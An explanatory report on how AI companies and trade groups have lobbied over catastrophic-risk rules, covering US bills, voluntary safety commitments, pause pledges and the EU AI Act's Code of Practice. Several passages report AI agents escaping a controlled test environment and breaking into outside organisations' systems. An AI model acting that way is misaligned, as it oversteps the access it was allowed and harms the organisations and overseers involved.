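# What AI companies have lobbied for on catastrophic-risk rules

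## Who speaks for AI companies, and what they are asked to accept

Companies that build advanced AI, the chipmakers that supply them and the trade associations that represent both lobby governments on AI law. Some of that lobbying concerns laws meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Recent US bills typically define a catastrophic risk as one that could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. That definition excludes bias, fraud and loss of privacy.

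Much of the vocabulary in these bills was already in use when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It argued that self-regulation would probably not protect the public, and that governments needed safety standards, visibility into developers' work and some means of enforcement. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, alongside academics and think-tank researchers, though their participation did not commit their employers to the proposals. AI company employees therefore helped develop the kinds of rules that the companies' lobbyists now argue over. Whether they were contributing expertise or beginning a process of regulatory capture (the bending of rules towards the industry they govern) depends on what happened to the rules afterwards.

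### The companies and the groups that speak for them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia all have their own policy staff, and their interests differ. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from their models, so a rule on frontier models affects their core business. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta lobby on AI alongside many other issues, including content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and copyright, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta has released the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many of its models for anyone to download, so it has a stake in any rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with those models. Nvidia sells chips, and export controls determine which countries it may sell them to.

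AI companies' lobbying operations grew quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 federal lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Of the 324, 31 worked at outside firms that had at least two of the six companies as clients, so one person may lobby for rivals.

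Investors lobby too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, makes money when the start-ups it backs grow, so AI rules that affect them also affect the firm. It also first registered to lobby in 2023, as Axios noted, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen has vocally opposed AI regulation. He now sits on the White House's AI advisory council, as do the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia.

Trade associations also speak for AI companies. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet represent technology companies, as does Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as centre-left. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents the US chip industry. The US Chamber of Commerce represents business in general, and most of its members buy AI from other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments,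 but it said it did not plan to lobby.

An association's position can differ from a member's for ordinary reasons. Its staff have to find a position that the companies paying dues can accept. Most of those companies will never train a frontier model, but they may still oppose a frontier law because they fear the precedent. A member that would accept audits can lose that argument inside the association and say nothing in public. A company can also speak warmly of regulation under its own name and deliberately leave the opposition to an association it helps fund. The association's letter looks the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence of any one member's position and better evidence of what the middle of the industry will accept.

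The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) shows how an association can accept a duty it dislikes to get a clause it wants. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that ITI's nonprofit arm flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft AI bill. The draft was too long to have been written in those four days, so the trip cannot have produced it, but the trip gave the executives time with people who would work on the next version. The draft combined safety audits every six months for large developers with a three-year bar on new state AI rules. ITI wants voluntary safety standards, according to Shaw, but it praised the draft, and its chief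 executive said he looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation".

### What a catastrophe law can demand

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. This costs little money, since the leading developers already write such documents, but they lose some freedom because a company that departs from a legally required framework can face a penalty. The duty is meant to keep a developer from reaching a dangerous capability without a plan, or from quietly dropping its plan. However, if the law lets the company decide what the framework contains, the company can promise very little.

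Incident reporting requires more of developers, because it concerns things that have already gone wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped the controlled environment of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reporting law sets who must be told about such an event and how soon, so that an authority can warn others before the same failure happens elsewhere. The developer has to monitor its own systems closely enough to notice an incident and then, often before it understands what happened, submit an account that journalists and plaintiffs may one day read. Lobbyists therefore focus on the definition of "incident" and the number of hours or days allowed for reporting.

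Whistleblower protection forbids a company from punishing employees who report a danger. It costs the company little money directly, but the company gives up control over confidential information and over who describes what happened. The protection guards against concealment and, unlike a duty on management to report, can still work when senior management is the problem.

Anderljung and colleagues treat disclosure and whistleblower protection as ways to show regulators what developers do. Neither stops a developer from doing anything. A third-party audit begins to, because an outside body checks the company's conduct and can find against it. The developer pays fees, loses staff time and gives outsiders some access to its most valuable secrets, but the public no longer has to take its word. Much depends on the standard the auditor applies, because one who checks only whether a developer followed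 its own framework must pass a company that followed a bad one.

Liability makes the developer pay for harm. Its cost has no obvious upper limit, and lawsuits also give the other side access to internal documents. In theory, a company that expects to pay for damage will spend more on avoiding it. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because the damage may exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Companies often ask for a safe harbour from liability, a clause that shields a developer which meets some stated condition. If the condition is publishing a framework, the liability law becomes little more than a duty to publish.

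The most demanding measure is the power to block a release. It would keep a model off the market when there is strong evidence that it is dangerous, even if the company disagrees. The developer can lose months of revenue and its lead over competitors, and it loses the final decision on its own product. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a stronger version, which would require a licence for deployment and perhaps for development itself. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the US government moved in June 2026 to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

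Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill that would give the government a blocking power. According to Mother Jones, citing Politico, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, and only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use. Because the threshold is so high, this power might constrain a developer less often than an audit every six months would.

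### Thresholds and preemption

Laws usually use two numbers to determine which companies they cover. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For a model that uses all its parameters at every step, 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations, a common threshold in US bills. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial filter for that reason. A fixed threshold becomes a worse filter over time because, as they also noted, better data and better algorithms can produce a top model with less compute.

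The other number is revenue, commonly $500 million a year. Together with the compute threshold, it defines a "large frontier developer" and exempts universities and start-ups from the heavier duties. It can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has trained a powerful model but sold little so far. Both numbers matter to lobbyists because a company can escape a law by getting either one raised, without opposing any of the duties in it.

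Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can undo even a well-drafted state statute. Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, when one state already requires a report within 3 days and another allows 30. Under floor preemption, the federal rule displaces only weaker state rules, so it replaces the 30-day rule but leaves the 3-day rule in force. Under ceiling preemption, it replaces both, so every developer has 15 days and no state may require faster reporting. A company that supports "a national standard" may mean either, and the difference often matters more to the company than any single duty in the bill.

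### How to tell what a company wants

In US legislatures, companies state their positions on a bill in letters to the committee or the sponsor. "Oppose" means that the company wants the bill to fail, and "support" means that it would accept the bill as written. "Support if amended" is harder to interpret because it depends on the amendments, which may fix a clumsy definition or remove the enforcement. Even if the sponsor grants most of them, the company may not move to "support".

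Testimony also includes answers that a company had less time to prepare. Responses to consultations are usually duller but more useful, since agencies ask about specific clauses and the replies are made public. A draft bill may be the best evidence, because whoever writes one has to commit to thresholds, exemptions and a regulator, while a blog post can be limited to principles.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and more than a dozen other bills and files, along with the offices its lobbyists contacted, but the federal disclosure form has no box for "support" or "oppose". Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point and adds that spending does not prove results.

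Election spending is a less precise guide to the policies AI companies want. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman are among the donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It had raised over $100 million by late 2025 and generally opposes AI regulation, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Brockman donated personally, so his donation does not establish OpenAI's position. Anthropic's ordinary PAC is an even weaker guide to policy positions. It gives to both parties, and employees fund it with at most $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

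These records don't include what companies say to legislators and their staff in private. A public statement has to please employees, customers and journalists as well as legislators, while a private request only has to persuade whoever is drafting the bill. A company may also endorse a bill that it expects to fail. In an example from outside catastrophic-risk policy, the advocacy group Issue One claims that Meta worked behind the scenes to add total legal immunity from child-safety and privacy claims to the Kids Online Safety Act. Most such claims about private lobbying come from opponents or unnamed sources, so a company's own letter or draft deserves more weight where one exists.

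### What they spend

Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report their spending every quarter. The table gives the reported amounts in millions of dollars. Its second-quarter figures come from Issue One and its third-quarter figures from Infobae, except for Meta's, reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
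|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | about 3.0 | – |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Amazon is near the top of this list. It spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, by Axios' count. TechNet reported spending $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and Elon Musk's social network X reported $190,000.

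The companies' lobbying figures are not fully comparable, because the disclosure form lets a filer use either the lobbying statute's definitions or those of the tax code, which also cover state legislation and appeals to the general public. Nvidia uses a tax-code method, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the statute's, so Nvidia's narrow lead over Anthropic in the third quarter may only reflect the difference in definitions. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' combined spending for that quarter at about $7.5 million, while their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the accounting methods, but the same three filed figures add up to the same total whichever method each company used. POGO presumably included other spending, perhaps from the separate filings of outside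 firms.

Lobbying spending rose on any count. POGO found that the three companies spent 61% more than a year earlier, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The purpose of the spending is less clear. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and a company that drafts a blocking power is asking for some regulation, even if it also asks for a high threshold for using it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

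Federal totals also miss much of the spending to influence catastrophic-risk rules. They combine lobbying on frontier safety with lobbying on data centres, chips and copyright. Filings under the statute's method leave out state lobbying, though states passed the first American laws on frontier models. Federal totals also exclude election spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, across all industries, at almost $130 million. Leading the Future alone raised more than three-quarters as much.

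## Voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to regulate companies like his. He proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems and said government intervention "will be critical", according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Licensing is a demanding measure, but a licence would have been easier for OpenAI to get than for a start-up with no compliance staff, so the proposal was not plainly against the company's interest. The testimony did not commit OpenAI to anything, but two months later the company made specific promises, none of which involved a licence.

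### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments, several of which concern catastrophic risk. The companies promised to "red-team" major new models, which means having testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The testers would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish their safety evaluations. They agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. The remaining promises,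 which had little to do with catastrophes, covered watermarks, research on bias, and AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 and owe no testing at all. Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. For the September group the White House changed the yardstick to each company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

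Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The companies said only that they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed them with the same caveat in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

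### Seoul and the promise to stop

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico story reporting that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

A month later, at the next summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including most of the large American developers, as well as xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

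The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, has a different structure from the White House list. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In that framework it would:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it;
- explain how its safeguards would keep risk below those thresholds;
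- describe what it would do if a model reached one.

The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The 2023 commitments did not go that far. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and singled out this promise. He added that regulation would obviously have to accompany the agreement.

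The rule is weak because each company applies it to itself. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do more harm than good, and it may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The only consequence of breaking the promise is criticism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, groups the White House and Seoul commitments with the companies' own policies and finds that this group has the weakest institutional design in its sample. There is no body to which a laboratory must justify its safety decisions.

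### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and looked for public evidence from all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the team then settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

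The average score overstates how well the companies did on catastrophic risk. Every company earned points for reporting what its models can do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. Most got full marks on watermarks, some only because they don't generate images or audio. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen companies zero for protecting model weights, and gave none full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed across all the listed risks, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

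These scores measure disclosure. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, and there are good reasons not to disclose security measures. The study also can't show that the pledges changed companies' behaviour, because it has no baseline from before them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledges partly recorded what the leading companies were already doing.

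The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, which is whether a signatory has published a framework. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing clause for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores. Most companies avoided firm commitments on major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues did the study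 at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

They graded only the texts, but they report one case where a company's conduct did not match its text. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, without the safety documentation it had promised. In August it published the final framework with the thresholds removed.

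The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The grades cover much more than whether companies kept their promises, including technical research, whistleblowing and military work. The institute also campaigns in this debate, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said on publication that the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Some of the index's findings don't depend on the experts' grading, such as the finding that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework two years after it signed at Seoul.

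| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
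| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | – | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

A dash means the study did not grade the company. The columns use different scales, so OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% reflects how much easier it is to produce some evidence of good practice than to write a framework that would satisfy a nuclear regulator. It does not show that OpenAI got worse. The companies rank in a fairly similar order across the three studies, with OpenAI and Anthropic near the top of each.

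### When a pause would cost something

Most of the promises so far cost the leading companies little. Pausing is expensive, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for future safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

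The reason is competition, and the argument is serious. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it falls behind and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) criticise how the industry governs itself but accept this part of its argument. They write that each company can slow itself down but none can slow the others. There is also a case for candour, because if Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they would not stop, keeping the pledge would have misled any legislator who relied on it.

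The critics answer that a pledge to pause is only worth having when rivals are close, because a company with a long lead can easily stop and hardly needs a promise to make it do so. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the change a moving goalpost, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it. One of the experts, Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley, said companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since dropping a promise to pause is not the same as planning to release an unsafe model, but the new policy does leave that possibility open.

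Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, whose promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for when a competitor is close. The signatories did reserve the right to change their "approaches" to meeting the promise if they gave reasons. That clause would cover a new kind of safeguard or a better test, but it is a stretch to read it as permission to continue whenever a rival is close.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had already observed that several frameworks measured risk relative to what competitors were doing, so one company's lower standard could become a reason for the others to lower theirs.

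By mid-2026 the companies had moved to conditional promises. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. All of this depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms, and nobody offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute noted that the proposals also didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These conditions show governments what an agreement would need to contain, but the promises don't oblige anyone to act until someone supplies the verification.

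### Outside evaluators, September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to find a step that did not depend on anyone else. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that the industry had to improve its most capable models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was right, though the details still needed work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, only Amodei and Altman made any commitments.

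The summer's events suggest why that access could matter. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, when the agents' break-in at Hugging Face came to light. An outsider with an employee's access might have asked about the traffic sooner, or might have missed it as the engineers did. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. That search did not require a pledge to admit evaluators. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's, and voluntary transparency can achieve little more than that.

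The September commitments still give nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. An evaluator who objects can warn the company or publish the objection, if the terms of access allow it, but the company can go ahead anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging such promises by whether they come with a named person who answers for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. Access alone does not give evaluators that power, and if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew that access, the penalty would again be embarrassment.

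There are early signs of outside scrutiny at Anthropic, though they fall short of permanent access. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the assessment among its references.

On 14 September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own remit without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the code leaves open who at the company may switch a model off and who is accountable if nobody does.

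### A draft for law, or a substitute for it

Voluntary commitments can be seen as a step toward regulation, in which companies try out a practice and show that it is workable, and legislators then make it compulsory. Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, said at the time of the Seoul summit that the commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". A more critical interpretation is that the commitments let companies and governments point to action while binding rules are delayed.

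Safety frameworks support the favorable view of voluntary commitments, that they can lead to binding rules. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish these frameworks. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish them and sets fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also give European regulators a framework. Both rules would have been harder to argue for if no company had already written one. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that once one developer adopts a practice, its competitors can no longer call it impractical.

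The best evidence for the hostile reading, that companies made pledges to head off regulation, concerns how governments acted. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In Washington, President Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers, but left in place the voluntary commitments of 2023, which were meant to last until regulation arrived. None of this proves that a company offered a pledge in order to stop a bill, or that any legislator dropped a bill because of a pledge. Proving that would require letters and amendments from particular legislative disputes. The Future of Life Institute does report a gap between what the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say about safety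 and the positions their companies take on legislation.

The two readings fit different promises. Publishing a framework was easy, and it later became a legal requirement. The promise to pause did not become one, because a statute that holds a company to its own framework enforces a pause only if the company has written one in. Such a law can discourage strong promises. Breaking a specific pledge in a framework risked bad publicity before SB 53 and now risks a fine, so a careful lawyer would advise removing the pledge. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge five months after California enacted the law. No evidence shows that the law was the reason, and competition explains the decision well enough, but every developer that revises a framework now has the same incentive to remove specific pledges.

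## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places duties on the developers of powerful models regardless of what they have promised in their own safety frameworks. A Code of Practice sets out how to meet those duties. Companies lobbied over both texts. They kept their models out of the Act's "high-risk" category, and the drafters loosened the Code, but the companies are still subject to the duties aimed at preventing catastrophes.

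### Two tiers of duties

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. A system that screens job applicants, for instance, can count as "high-risk" and must then meet strict requirements such as human oversight. General-purpose models, which developers can build into thousands of different products, have separate rules in two tiers.

The lower tier covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that affects the EU market through their reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is wider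 than the American idea of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths. In practice, the Commission, the EU's executive, has named much the same dangers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), its list includes cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

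A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. That is a tenth of the threshold common in US bills. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion training tokens just passes it, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The test does not include revenue, which US bills commonly count as well.

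RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the wording of the additional duties for providers in the upper tier. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the Commission when they are developing such a model and keep it secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source models are exempt from some of the lower tier's paperwork but not from any of these duties, which matters to a company like Meta that has given away model weights.

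The Act leaves many details open, such as how much testing is enough, and the Code of Practice fills them in. Providers may rely on an approved code to show that they comply until Europe has a formal technical standard. A provider that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Code falls short of a full safe harbour because the Act reserves the stronger "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow a formal standard. It is still the easiest way to satisfy the regulator, so companies had reason to lobby over its wording. OpenAI later proposed that signing it should count as compliance in California too.

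### Who should carry the duties

The first dispute, in 2022 and 2023, was about the "high-risk" label. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described Commission documents that TIME magazine had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

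That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified generative AI as high-risk if its output could pass for a human's. It wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check. It also asked for permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

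Google and Microsoft lobbied in the same direction, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on the company that applies an AI system to a high-risk use, not on the company that built the underlying general-purpose model. The argument has some merit, because a hospital or an employer knows what it is using a model for, and the model's developer often doesn't. But the customer usually can't inspect or retrain the model, and it is often a much smaller company than the developer.

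The argument is weakest for catastrophic risks. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen will not comply with rules for deployers. And when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, no customer was involved, so only the developer could have prevented it.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it dropped the amendment on human-seeming content. It put "foundation models" in their own category, with a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said that a further exemption, for systems that only assist human decisions, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

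Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, concluded that "they got what they asked for." The documents confirm this but don't establish that OpenAI caused the changes, because two much larger companies wanted the same thing and legislators may have found the argument persuasive on its merits. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its comments.

The white paper is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's later statements. It argued that the company's models should not fall under the Act's high-risk rules, but eight months later OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Later that month, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

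The companies' victory weakened protection against catastrophic risk less than it might seem. The high-risk rules concern transparency, traceability and human oversight in sensitive uses, and they would have been poorly suited to dealing with bioweapons or runaway agents. The final Act kept general-purpose models in a separate category, as OpenAI preferred, but it also put binding duties on the developers of the most capable ones. Google and Microsoft had wanted the heaviest burden to fall on their customers, but for systemic risk it falls on the companies themselves.

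### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025). Industry disliked the first drafts. In a confidential paper it circulated in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU (quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory, *Coded for Privileged Access*).

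The third draft, issued on 11 March 2025, gave providers more discretion. The drafters removed the key performance indicators, which measured whether a company had met its commitments, according to the legal information service Lexis+. They also asked each provider to define its own criteria for deciding when a systemic risk was acceptable.

Both changes make the Code harder to enforce. Without an indicator, the regulator has to argue that a company's measures were inadequate, and the company's engineers will know more about the model than the regulator does. Letting companies set their own criteria repeats the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, and a company that sets its own limits can also change them, as xAI did in 2025.

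The changes can also be reasonably defended. The science of evaluation moves fast, and a number that looked sensible in March 2025 could have been useless a year later. The Code was also voluntary, so it depended on the leading developers signing. And the Commission has the legal power to test a company's claims, which nobody had under the Seoul commitments.

Lobbying continued after the third draft. On its policy blog, DisCo, the CCIA called for a "sufficiently flexible" Code that would fit with EU leaders' ambition to reduce the regulatory burden on business. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face objected to the drafters' choice of systemic risks, as it had since the first draft. It wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. Industry lobbyists also resisted giving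 outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, and asked the drafters to accept alternatives such as bug bounties and independent research.

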